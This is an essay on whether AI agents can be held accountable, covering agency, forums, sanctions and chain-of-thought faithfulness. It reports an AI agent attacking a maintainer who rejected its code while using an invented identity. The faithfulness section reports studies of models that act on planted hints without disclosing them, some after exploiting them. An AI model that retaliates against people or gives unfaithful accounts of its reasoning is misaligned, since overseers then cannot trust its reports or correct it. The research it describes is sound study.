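# Goal-Pursuing Machines and the Standing to Be Held Accountable

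## Having goals and being answerable for what one does

The accountability argument against machine decision-makers is roughly that some roles must stay with people, because others can dismiss, sue or vote out a person who does the job badly, but not a machine. Its best-known statement is a single page said to come from a 1979 internal IBM training. It opens with "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer "must never make a management decision". The page has new readers now that companies hand work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction.

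It is hard to establish whether the page really came from IBM. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) collects what is known about its origin. Willison believes that a Twitter user, @bumblebike, first shared the image in February 2017. The same user said that it came from internal training in 1979, and wrote in December 2021 that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. Jonty Wareing, who investigated the page's history, reported that somebody had found it among their father's work documents. He also wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where a reference staff member searched the collection several times and found nothing. That proves little, since branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archives. The date and the company therefore rest on one person's account, and citing the page as IBM policy goes beyond the evidence. The page's argument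 does not depend on who printed it.

As printed, though, it has only one premise, and the conclusion does not follow from that premise alone. With the missing step supplied, it reads:

1. Nobody can ever hold a computer accountable.
2. Only those whom somebody can hold accountable may make management decisions. (This is the missing step.)
3. Therefore a computer may never make a management decision.

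The claim about computers is partly about machines and partly about institutions, and a change in either could make it false. The missing premise is a rule about what may be given power, namely that whatever makes a decision must itself be answerable for it. No fact about computers could prove or refute that rule. A weaker rule would let anything make a decision as long as somebody answers for the result. A manager who lets software approve refunds, and who answers for those refunds, follows the weaker rule but breaks the stronger one. The page's conclusion follows only from the stronger rule, so it helps to ask anyone who quotes the page which rule they hold.

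### What it takes to have goals

Nothing in the argument requires machines to be inert. A machine can pursue goals in a perfectly good sense, and philosophers have a fairly exact account of that sense. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, counts something as an intentional agent if it meets three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are (its "beliefs").
- It has states that set how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals").
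- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

He uses himself as an example. He believes there is tea in the kitchen, he wants tea, and he goes to the kitchen. "Intentional" is a technical word here for states that are about something. The conditions do not include consciousness or knowing right from wrong.

Because an observer usually cannot look inside a thing and find its beliefs, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) proposes a test based on predicting its behaviour. From the *physical stance*, a person predicts behaviour from a thing's material and the laws of physics, as a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, a person ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or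 a battery. The *intentional stance* is for cases where even the design is unknown. The observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and purpose and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and extensively is a true believer.

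Animals pass the test for having goals. Dennett points out that people catch more animals when they design traps by reasoning about what the animal knows, prefers and wants to avoid.

Firms also qualify as goal-pursuing agents. Economists explain a firm's behaviour by treating it as a rational actor that seeks profit, and List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit that model better than any human being. To the objection that this is shorthand for what the managers want, he replies that social scientists cannot explain how firms behave without ascribing goals to them. He thinks this gives a provisional reason to believe the goals are real, much as physicists have reason to believe in gravity because they cannot explain falling bodies without it. The rules for combining members' opinions can even give a group a view that none of its members holds.

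One current example of an AI agent is OpenClaw, an open-source system that carries out long workflows with minimal human intervention. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe et al., 2026) discusses an incident in which an OpenClaw agent offered a code change to an open-source project, the project's maintainer rejected it, and the agent then attacked the maintainer without being told to. The agent easily meets List's conditions because it registered the rejection, had an aim that the rejection frustrated, and acted on both. It also operated under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person who ran it.

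For Dennett, many systems pass the test, including the chess computer that will not take a knight because it would lose a rook, and even the thermostat that turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" the room is warm enough. For List, being predictable in this way is only evidence of agency. Something is an agent because it actually has the three features, and he adds that some simple systems are better regarded as advanced tools. The two philosophers would disagree about thermostats, but sophisticated AI systems qualify on either view, so a board or a legislator does not need to resolve the dispute. The standard for having goals is low, however. Meeting it shows that a machine's conduct is worth predicting and guarding against, but does not settle whether anyone can call the machine to account.

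### What it takes to be accountable

In political talk, "accountability" is mostly a word of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow definition. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

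The forum is whoever is entitled to the explanation, such as an employer, a court or an electorate. Bovens sorts the forums that public bodies face into at least five kinds: political ones such as parliaments and voters, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and interest groups and clients. They ask for different information and apply different standards, so the same conduct can satisfy one but not another. Bovens cites Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption, who had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice. He counts the ruin of her public image and career among the consequences, although no court ordered it.

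Answerability is the part of this relation in which one gives reasons for what one did and defends them under questioning. A forum that sees only results can still reward and punish, but it cannot tell whether a bad result came from a bad decision or a reasonable one. For many roles, that is what the forum most needs to know.

Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because he thinks an actor who risks nothing is merely supplying information. He requires the possibility of a sanction, which is a consequence that a forum imposes for conduct it has judged bad. A forum that never uses its powers still holds the actor to account. He prefers the wider word "consequences" because forums also give rewards, and because ombudsmen in many countries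 secure redress even though they cannot formally punish anybody.

Under this definition, neither transparency nor control is enough to make a machine accountable, though either might easily be mistaken for accountability. A system that logs every step gives a forum evidence, but the system has not been held to account unless a particular forum examines the log and judges the conduct. Bovens treats orders, financial incentives and regulations as ways of directing behaviour that do not in themselves involve any explanation. By the same reasoning, an operator who can switch a machine off at any moment has a great deal of control over it, but that alone does not hold it to account.

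The definition also reveals a weakness in the missing premise of the IBM argument. Bovens describes democratic government as a chain in which voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants, and each group accounts to the one that delegated to it. Voters act as a forum and never have to account to one, yet they make some of the most important decisions in public life. So it cannot be true that only the accountable may decide. The premise is much more plausible if it covers only people who exercise power on behalf of others, such as managers, ministers and judges, and its defenders should probably adopt that reading.

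### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing damages

A hypothetical case helps distinguish several things that people call "being responsible". A hospital uses an AI agent to schedule surgery. The agent wrongly cancels an urgent operation, and the patient dies.

The agent caused the death, at least in part, but that does little to show that it is responsible. List observes that a hurricane causes enormous damage and nobody holds it responsible. Having goals doesn't show responsibility either, because animals have goals too and we do not put them on trial. If no human was at fault either, some philosophers would call the case a responsibility gap, meaning a harm caused by a machine for which, they claim, nobody can fairly be held responsible.

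Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. According to List, an agent is morally responsible only if it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond to that judgment, has the information it needs, and controls what it does. He argues that a future machine could meet all of these conditions, but pursuing goals is not enough to show that a machine does.

The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of moral responsibility. Conduct is *attributable* to a person when it expresses that person's values and character. The person is *accountable* for it when others may also make demands of them and hold a failure to meet those demands against them. *Holding others responsible* quotes his view that one is always responsible "to others for something". Shoemaker (2011) argued for three kinds in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. According to a review of his later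 book *Responsibility from the Margins* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns an evaluation of character, answerability of judgment, and accountability of the regard one shows for others. A person can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another, and the same might hold for a machine. The scheduling agent may have weighed its options badly, and we can criticise how it weighed them, but it is doubtful that the agent could show regard or contempt for a patient.

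Shoemaker and Bovens use nearly the same terms to mean different things. Shoemaker asks what kind of blame fits an agent, while Bovens asks whether an arrangement exists in which somebody must explain what was done and may face consequences for it. Someone can be accountable in Bovens's sense without deserving blame, as when a minister answers to parliament, and sometimes resigns, over a mistake by officials that the minister knew nothing about. Someone can also deserve blame without ever facing a forum, as a swindler who is never caught does.

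Legal liability is a duty that a court can enforce, usually a duty to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that writers on computing often conflate it with responsibility in general. In the hospital case, the law could hold the hospital strictly liable, making it pay without finding that anyone there did wrong. Negligence law also requires less than moral responsibility does. One of the referees of List's paper pointed out that courts measure conduct against an objective standard of reasonableness, so a machine with no moral understanding might still act "unreasonably" and make its deployer liable. Both routes compensate the family without giving them an explanation, and an insurer may settle the claim before anyone has offered one.

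The IBM page raises the question of who has to account for it. In most hospitals, that would be a medical director or a chief executive, before a board, a regulator or an inquiry. Answering the other three questions does not settle this one.

The well-known position of Floridi and Sanders (2004) seems to contradict this page outright. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, they argue that a machine can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call something an agent if it responds to stimuli by changing its state, can change state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether a system qualifies depends on how much detail one uses to describe it. They then define morality as a threshold on the agent's observable behaviour. The agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Floridi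 and Sanders call such an agent "accountable", meaning that it is the source of the good or evil, and reserve "responsible" for something stronger.

In that sense machines clearly qualify, and the scheduling agent is accountable for the death. The sense is useful to an engineer who has to find and fix the faulty component. But it involves no forum, reasons or consequences, so it doesn't affect the IBM argument. Anyone who cites Floridi and Sanders against the page is using "accountable" in a different sense from the page. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents (2008)*, a reply to their work, returns to the people who design the machine and asks whether an agent that rewrites its own program could ever become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does.

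### Standing as something institutions confer

Even if a machine could explain itself well and penalties changed its behaviour, it would not be accountable to anybody until some institution treated it as a party that owes an account of its actions. Standing to be held accountable is this recognised status.

Nguyen and colleagues explain the idea with a comparison from the philosopher John Searle. Company law and a company's own rules create the position of director and determine how a person comes to hold it, so knowing how to run a company does not make someone a director. Being accountable is the same sort of status. It requires its holder to justify their conduct, submit to judgment and bear the consequences, and institutions normally confer it on those they expect to be able to do so.

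The word "expect" matters because someone can have the status without the ability, or the ability without the status. A company can appoint a director who never reads the papers and could not explain its decisions. The appointment is valid, but it does not provide the accountability it was supposed to. Conversely, an adviser whom nobody has appointed may understand every decision and owe no one an account. Both status and ability are open questions for a machine, so "can never be held accountable" has two readings. It may mean that no institution has given machines the status, which a legislature could change. Or it may mean that conferring the status would be pointless, because a machine cannot explain its decisions or feel the consequences. Nguyen and colleagues take the second view of today's systems and argue that better engineering or regulation will not remove the obstacle. Their comparison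 with directorships does not establish that much. It shows that ability alone is not enough for standing and that standing without ability does not provide accountability, but we can only learn what a particular machine is able to do by examining it.

### The order of the checks

Someone deciding whether a machine may hold a role can therefore break the IBM argument into smaller questions. The first is what the role's sanctions are for, since that determines how much the other answers matter. It then makes sense to examine the machine, the people around it, and finally changes in the law.

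1. **What are the role's sanctions for?** If dismissal serves only to get rid of a poor performer, replacing the machine may do just as well. If the sanction is there to declare publicly that somebody did wrong, replacement will not do it.
2. **Can the machine explain its own conduct?** The forum needs the considerations that actually produced the decision. A fluent justification composed afterwards may not contain them.
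3. **Do sanctions have any effect on the machine?** A penalty that leaves its later behaviour unchanged cannot discourage anything.
4. **Who answers in its place?** If the machine fails on explanation or on sanctions, the role may still be open to it, provided that an identifiable person or company takes on the account.
5. **Can that person really answer?** A named supervisor who could neither understand the decision nor stop it has the status without the ability, like the director who never reads the papers.
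6. **Could the law make the machine itself liable, and would that add anything?** A board can work through every earlier question on its own authority, but this one needs a legislature or a court.

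## What dismissal, lawsuits and elections each achieve

Suppose a hospital's finance director ignores repeated warnings about a supplier, and the hospital loses £1 million. The board dismisses her and then sues her. These steps could have four different effects. Other managers may become more careful after seeing what happened to her (deterrence). The hospital gets a new finance director, who may be better at the job (selection). It may get some of its money back (compensation). The board also declares publicly that she did wrong (condemnation).

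Most sanctions do several of these things at once, but one can happen without another. A company may dismiss one employee because it is closing a department and another for theft. Both may lose the same income, but the company condemns only the one who stole.

Each function also requires something different of whoever or whatever the sanction falls on:

- Deterrence requires a stake in the future. The target must want something that the forum can take away, see the penalty coming, and be able to change its conduct because of it.
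- Selection requires a stable identity. The one who leaves must be the one who performed badly, and its past conduct must be a guide to what it would have done next.
- Compensation requires assets, which may belong to the target or to somebody who pays on its behalf.
- Condemnation requires a target that can grasp the judgment, or at least an audience that can. An inquiry can find that a dead official lied. The official will never hear of it, but the people he lied to may care about it a great deal.

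Selection and compensation therefore don't require the target to have any particular mental capacities, but deterrence does, and so does condemnation when it is meant to make the wrongdoer understand the wrong.

### Dismissal

The best-known economic model of dismissal comes from Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*. They wanted to explain why wages do not fall until everybody who wants a job has one. Their answer is that employers cannot watch their workers all the time and so rely on the threat of dismissal. The threat is empty if a dismissed worker can walk straight into another job at the same pay. For it to work, this condition must hold:

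chance of detection × loss from dismissal ≥ gain from misconduct

In their notation, the condition is q(V_E − V_U) ≥ e, where q is the rate at which the employer catches shirkers, V_E and V_U are a worker's expected lifetime utility when employed and when unemployed, and e is the effort that shirking saves.

Suppose a building inspector could save £5,000 worth of effort a year by signing certificates without visiting the buildings. Her employer would catch her after two years on average, so q is 0.5 a year. To deter her, losing the job must cost her at least £10,000, because 0.5 × £10,000 = £5,000. If it would cost her only £6,000, her expected loss would be £3,000 a year, less than the £5,000 she gains by cheating, so the threat of dismissal would not deter her.

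The employer can respond by checking more often or by making the job worth more to her. How much more depends on how quickly she could find another one. Let u be the unemployment rate, b the share of workers who leave their jobs each year for unrelated reasons, and r the rate at which workers discount the future. If there are no unemployment benefits, the lowest wage that prevents shirking is

w = e + (e/q)(b/u + r)

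With b at 10% and r at 5%, a dismissed inspector would be out of work for about six months when unemployment is 5%, and her wage must be at least £25,500. When unemployment is 2%, she would be out of work for only about eleven weeks, and her wage must be at least £55,500. At full employment, no wage is high enough. Unemployment benefits also weaken the threat of dismissal because they replace some of the lost income. For the same reason, a chief executive whose contract guarantees two years' salary on dismissal has much less to fear from the board.

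If the condition holds, nobody shirks, so the employer never has to dismiss anyone for shirking. Deterrence can therefore succeed without anyone being sanctioned. Selection, by contrast, requires actual dismissals, because a board can't replace a bad performer without dismissing them.

Shapiro and Stiglitz deliberately left selection out of their model by assuming that all workers are identical, so a replacement is exactly as good as the person who left. Dismissal also carries no stigma, because the next employer knows that the applicant is no worse than anybody else and infers only that her old firm paid too little to keep her honest. Shapiro and Stiglitz call identical workers their strongest assumption, and they accept that real employers do look at an applicant's history. In practice, a dismissal can come up in later job interviews, which makes it a stronger deterrent than the lost wages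 alone and also lets other employers learn of the condemnation.

Dismissal does not compensate anyone for the harm. An employer could also get money by requiring a deposit that the worker forfeits for misconduct, but Shapiro and Stiglitz see two problems with this. The worker may not have the money, and the employer has a reason to falsely allege misconduct and keep the deposit, since outsiders cannot easily check how hard somebody worked. Dismissal creates no such temptation in their model, because an employer who fires an honest worker merely gets an identical one at the same wage. With any penalty, it is worth asking what the forum gains by imposing it.

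### Lawsuits

Damages transfer money from whoever caused the harm to the victim, so both compensation and deterrence depend on the defendant having money to take. A defendant is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) formally models how this affects incentives. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000, because $30,000 is all they can lose.

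Suppose a precaution that costs £50,000 cuts the chance of a £1,000,000 harm from 10% to 2%. It is worth taking, because it removes 8% × £1,000,000 = £80,000 of expected harm. A firm that can cover the full loss saves that £80,000 in expected damages, so it takes the precaution. A firm with £100,000 in assets saves only 8% × £100,000 = £8,000, so it doesn't. The precaution starts to pay for itself only when the firm has £625,000 to lose. (These sums ignore the fact that money spent on precautions is no longer there for victims. Shavell avoids the same complication by treating care as effort rather than money.)

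The poorer firm also has too little reason to stay out of the business. Without the precaution, it exposes other people to £100,000 of expected harm but expects to pay only £10,000, so it will take on any activity that earns it more than £10,000. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

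All of this assumes that the firm is strictly liable, whether or not it was careless. The negligence rule does somewhat better, because a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the harm occurs. The firm therefore compares the precaution's £50,000 cost with 10% of its assets, and takes the precaution if it has more than £500,000. A firm with £550,000 would take it under the negligence rule but not under strict liability. Neither rule gives the firm with £100,000 enough reason to take it, and that firm's victims recover at most a tenth of a £1,000,000 loss.

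Insurance could cover the damages that poor defendants cannot pay, but they have little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, but its effect on care depends on whether the insurer can verify precautions. If it can, a fair premium for £1,000,000 of cover falls from £100,000 to £20,000 when the firm takes the precaution, so the firm saves £80,000 by spending £50,000. If it cannot, the premium stays the same, and compulsory insurance compensates victims in full but gives the firm no financial reason to be careful. The firm may even take less care than an uninsured firm, which at least risks its own assets.

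Shavell goes through several other remedies, and all of them have drawbacks:

- Lawmakers can require a minimum level of assets. This keeps out some firms that ought to be let in. A chemical plant might be able to cause several million dollars of damage while its expected losses are only about $100,000, and a $2 million requirement would exclude an owner who was willing to pay that $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that compulsory insurance can also shut out people with few assets.
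- Courts can extend liability to somebody connected with the defendant, such as an employer or a parent company. This reduces risk only if that party has assets at stake and can control what the defendant does.
- A regulator can order the precaution directly, provided that it knows which precautions to order. The firm still does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may still take on too much dangerous business.
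- Criminal law can threaten prison, which frightens people who have no money to lose. Prison is expensive, though, and it does not pay the victim.

Shavell derived these results from a model rather than measurements, so they do not establish how many poorly funded firms are careless. Some will take care out of conscience or concern for their reputation, though damages give them little reason to.

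A lawsuit condemns the defendant if it ends in a finding of negligence, but not if it ends in an award under strict liability. A defendant who settles may pay the whole claim without admitting anything. English courts can also award nominal damages, a token sum that marks the violation of a right when the claimant has lost no money. A claimant who only wants the violation recognized can get that even from a defendant with hardly any assets.

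Lawsuits are a poor means of selection. Damages may bankrupt a careless firm, but one with good insurance survives. The owners of the bankrupt firm may also start another under a new name, and then the lawsuit has not removed the people who needed replacing.

### Elections as a threat

Voters can only keep a mayor or replace her; they cannot fine her or cut her salary. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, asked how much control this choice gives voters over politicians who care only about themselves. Elections also give office-holders their authority.

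In his model, politicians cannot bind themselves to keep promises, so voters ignore promises and look only at results. Results depend partly on effort and partly on circumstances, such as the state of the world economy, and voters cannot tell how much each contributed. They set a standard and re-elect the incumbent if results meet it.

A numerical example shows why a moderate standard works best. Let results equal effort multiplied by circumstances, where circumstances are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and let another term be worth 80 units of effort to the incumbent. Suppose voters re-elect her only if the result is at least 40. When circumstances are at 0.8, she needs 50 units of effort to reach 40, so she makes the effort. At 0.5 she needs the full 80. Below 0.5 she would need more than 80, so she does nothing. Voters therefore get 40 half of the time, an average of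 20. If they demanded only 20, they would get it three-quarters of the time, an average of 15. If they demanded 60, they would get it a quarter of the time, also an average of 15.

This calculation treats the value of office as fixed. In Ferejohn's full solution, voters keep the same standard in every term. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, showed that this part is mistaken. Voters do better with a standard that becomes more lenient over time, because it gets more effort from the politician early on. The correction changes the best standard but not the basic mechanism.

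Ferejohn found that voters have more control when the office is worth more and when losing it is more final. Control is weaker in a two-party system, where the losing party can expect to return to office soon. It disappears if voters judge the incumbent only by what they personally received. The incumbent then needs to satisfy only a bare majority and picks the voters who ask for least. Those left out lower their demands to be included, until voters demand nothing and receive nothing. Ferejohn's solution is for voters to judge by a common measure, such as the performance of the whole economy. A company board whose members represent rival shareholders could have the same problem with a chief executive.

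The threat of not being re-elected also fails in a politician's final term. Ferejohn discusses earlier work by the economist Robert Barro, in which everyone knows when a politician's career will end. If voters refuse to give her a last term because they could not influence her during it, the term before becomes her last, and the same problem arises there. One proposed solution is a pension that she forfeits for misconduct, so that she still has something to lose when she faces no more elections.

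Losing an election is not good evidence of wrongdoing. In Ferejohn's model, all politicians have the same abilities and preferences, and an incumbent loses when circumstances are so bad that no other politician would have done better. Voters remove her anyway, because nobody would believe a threat of removal that they never carried out.

### Elections as a choice between people

Voters may have a simpler reason to remove her: somebody else would do the job better. In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) contrasts this kind of selection with using elections to punish poor performance. His definition of accountability also requires less than Bovens's. One person is accountable to another if they are supposed to act on the other's behalf and the other can sanction or reward them for it. This definition doesn't require anyone to explain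 anything, and selection can work without explanations.

Suppose that half of all candidates are good, and that good ones perform well in 80% of their terms and bad ones in 40%. Out of 100 new office-holders, 10 of the 50 good ones and 30 of the 50 bad ones will have a bad first term. An incumbent who has had a bad first term therefore has a 25% chance (10 in 40) of being good, while a new candidate has a 50% chance. The incumbent has a 50% chance of performing well next term and the new candidate has a 60% chance, so voters should choose the new candidate.

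If voters always remove an incumbent after a bad first term, the chance of a good second term rises only from 60% to 64%, and they remove ten good office-holders along with the 30 bad ones. Voters make better decisions when they have a longer record to judge. After two good terms and then a bad one, the chance that the incumbent is good is still 57%, so voters should keep her.

These sums do not depend on what the incumbent wants. Voters would have the same reason to replace an incumbent who did not care about re-election, or who wanted nothing at all, and they would gain just as much. Selection therefore works even on such an incumbent, which may matter when the office-holder is a machine.

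The calculations do depend on identity. The 25% figure is useful only if the incumbent would be much the same next term as she was last term. The challenger must also be chosen independently of the incumbent. If he is her protégé and keeps all her advisers, his chance of being good is probably closer to 25% than to 50%, and voters change very little by electing him.

Threats and selection can also interfere with each other. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models both together. In the model, some politicians always work hard, while others are opportunists who like holding office and dislike effort. Voters see only results, which reflect effort imperfectly, and decide each term whether to keep the incumbent or draw a new politician from the pool.

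When hard work is not too burdensome, results are informative and politicians care enough about the future, the fear of removal can make even opportunists work hard in every term. But the same conditions also allow a lasting pattern in which voters sometimes remove an incumbent with a good record and spells of shirking keep coming back. Voters do this because they expect an opportunist with that record to slacken more than a new one would. Kartik and colleagues compare this to a civil service in which routine replacement removes the reason to build a reputation.

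When fear of removal cannot make opportunists work hard in every term, voters eventually remove every opportunist who takes office and end up with a good politician whom they keep permanently. Intuitively, voters can eventually identify an opportunist who sometimes fails to work hard, but they cannot distinguish one who always works hard from a good politician.

The result should reassure anyone who worries that an office-holder is hard to deter, but it holds only in the long run. It depends on the pool containing some good candidates, politicians never changing type, and replacement being fairly easy. It also puts no limit on the harm done before a good candidate is found. Voters may be able to tolerate several poor mayors during that search, but a hospital cannot accept a series of poor surgeons while it looks for a good one.

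### Evidence from Brazilian audits

Brazil offers unusually good evidence on whether elections change conduct, because an anti-corruption programme there audits randomly chosen municipalities and publishes the results. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports to compare corruption under mayors who could stand for re-election and mayors who could not. Mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27% fewer resources.

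This looks more like deterrence than selection. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row, so those who could not stand again had already won re-election once. Voters had had a chance to remove the worst of them, yet these mayors still stole more than those who could stand again. But the evidence is weaker than an experiment, because nobody assigned mayors to first and second terms at random. Second-term mayors have also had longer to learn how to steal, and the comparison has to rule that out as the explanation.

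In a 2010 draft, Ferraz and Finan reported that the difference was larger where courts were less likely to punish corruption. That makes sense if one sanction can substitute for another, since the threat of losing an election adds less restraint when a mayor already fears a judge. The difference was also larger where people had less access to information, which is surprising if voters can deter only misconduct they find out about. Perhaps exposure in well-informed places restrains even mayors who cannot stand again.

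For evidence on selection, Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared municipalities audited before an election with those audited afterwards. The programme chose municipalities at random, so the main difference should be that voters in the first group could learn the results before they voted. The early audits reduced the incumbent's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more where there was a local radio station. So voters act on evidence of past conduct when it reaches them, but it doesn't follow that the new mayors stole less, which is what selection is supposed to achieve.

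Diaz (2023) argues in *Mayors Reduce Spending in Response to Increased Monitoring to Minimize Electoral Backlash* that mayors act early to avoid trouble with voters, while noting recent evidence that suggests only sanctions from central government work. If Diaz is right, counting the mayors who lose office understates the effect of elections, because it leaves out those who changed their conduct in time.

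### Finding out what a role's sanctions are for

Anyone deciding about a particular role can test which functions of a sanction matter by imagining that it served only one of them. If an employer quietly replaced a bad performer and blamed nobody, that would probably be enough for someone who plans delivery routes. It would not be enough for a judge who had sold verdicts, because the people who lost those cases are owed a public finding that the judge did wrong. Similarly, if an insurer paid every victim in full and nothing else happened, few people would ask for more after a dented car. But after a death caused by a false safety certificate, the family would want to know that somebody had judged the conduct, and the public would want some assurance that other inspectors now visit the buildings they certify.

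The need for deterrence also depends on what else protects people. If a colleague rechecks every certificate before anyone relies on it, a careless inspector does little damage and the employer can replace her. If nobody checks until a building falls, replacing her comes too late, so safety depends heavily on her fearing the consequences for herself or being conscientious anyway.

| Sanction | Deterrence | Selection | Compensation | Condemnation |
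|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Works if the chance of detection times the loss from dismissal is at least the gain from misconduct | Works if past conduct predicts future conduct and the replacement is likely to be better | None | Only if the employer makes misconduct the stated reason |
| Lawsuit | Works up to the value of the defendant's assets; insurance can weaken it | Incidental, for example when damages bankrupt a careless firm | Up to the assets of the defendant and any insurer | Strong with a finding of fault; weak under strict liability or after a settlement |
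| Election | Works if office is valuable, defeat is lasting and another term is possible | Works if past results predict future ones and challengers differ from the incumbent | None | Weak, since voters give no joint reasons and may be reacting to bad luck |

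## Checking whether a machine can explain its own conduct

An employer who only wants to replace bad performers can go by results, but most other forums want an explanation before they impose a sanction. "Explanation" can mean several things. After the hospital's scheduling agent cancelled the urgent operation, an inquiry might want any of these:

- **A record.** When did the agent cancel, what information did it have, and whom did it notify?
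- **A cause.** What made the agent cancel, and what would have had to be different for the operation to go ahead?
- **A justification that somebody stands behind.** Was there a good reason to cancel, and who will defend it?

The cause of a decision may not justify it. Suppose the agent cancelled the operation because two patients had the same surname and it merged their files. That error fully explains the cancellation but does not excuse anyone. A justification can also be sound without having influenced the decision. If the surgeon was ill that morning, it was right to postpone, even if the agent knew nothing about the illness. If investigators accept the illness as the explanation, they will leave the fault in place, and the agent will merge files again when two patients share a surname.

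Logs can show whether the agent opened the consultant's letter, but not how much the letter affected its decision. Researchers use interpretability tools to look for the cause. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers can read these or alter them to see how the output changes. This requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually lacks. The findings also describe patterns inside the model, which are not yet reasons that a family could dispute.

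In its own statements, a model seems to recount what it did, say why and defend it. These statements include the explanation that comes with an answer and the *chain of thought*, the working that many models write out before answering. Researchers call such statements *faithful* if they match what led the model to its answer.

### Planting a hint

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If the model switched to that answer, the hint was probably the reason, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so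 length does not indicate candour. Models whose training rewards led them to exploit hints more often mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The hints all pointed to wrong answers, and included a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given before, and an answer key obtained without permission. A hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and larger models did not reliably do better.

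These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the scoring was more generous and the model may have changed. Scoring the same 10,276 cases a second way gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a faithfulness rate unless the vendor describes the test.

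Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, the professor's opinion in 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. That is awkward for investigators, who would particularly want to know whether a decision came from deference to a senior person or reluctance to reverse an earlier decision.

A forum that sees only a model's final answer may also miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its chain of thought. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

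Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. When they sampled many explanations from small models, the chance that at least one mentioned a professor's hint rose sharply, reaching nearly 90% for one model with 16 attempts. Extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or in marks beside the answers. Some chains of thought omitted the hint but still affected the answer, which changed when they replaced the chain with three dots.

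An omission does not prove that the rest of an explanation was invented. But a forum usually gets one explanation, not 16, and an explanation that leaves out the decisive factor can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

Another test is whether the written steps are needed. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that in the general-purpose models it tested, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks. Some tasks were easy, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative, and a model may not need written steps for those. Even so, the steps may have had little to do with the answer.

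### Predicting the next decision

A more favourable result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. They showed other AI models a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and asked them to predict the decision for a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

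gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20 = 25%. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests the explanations contain some information that an outsider could not have worked out.

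However, 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men but contradicted that principle.

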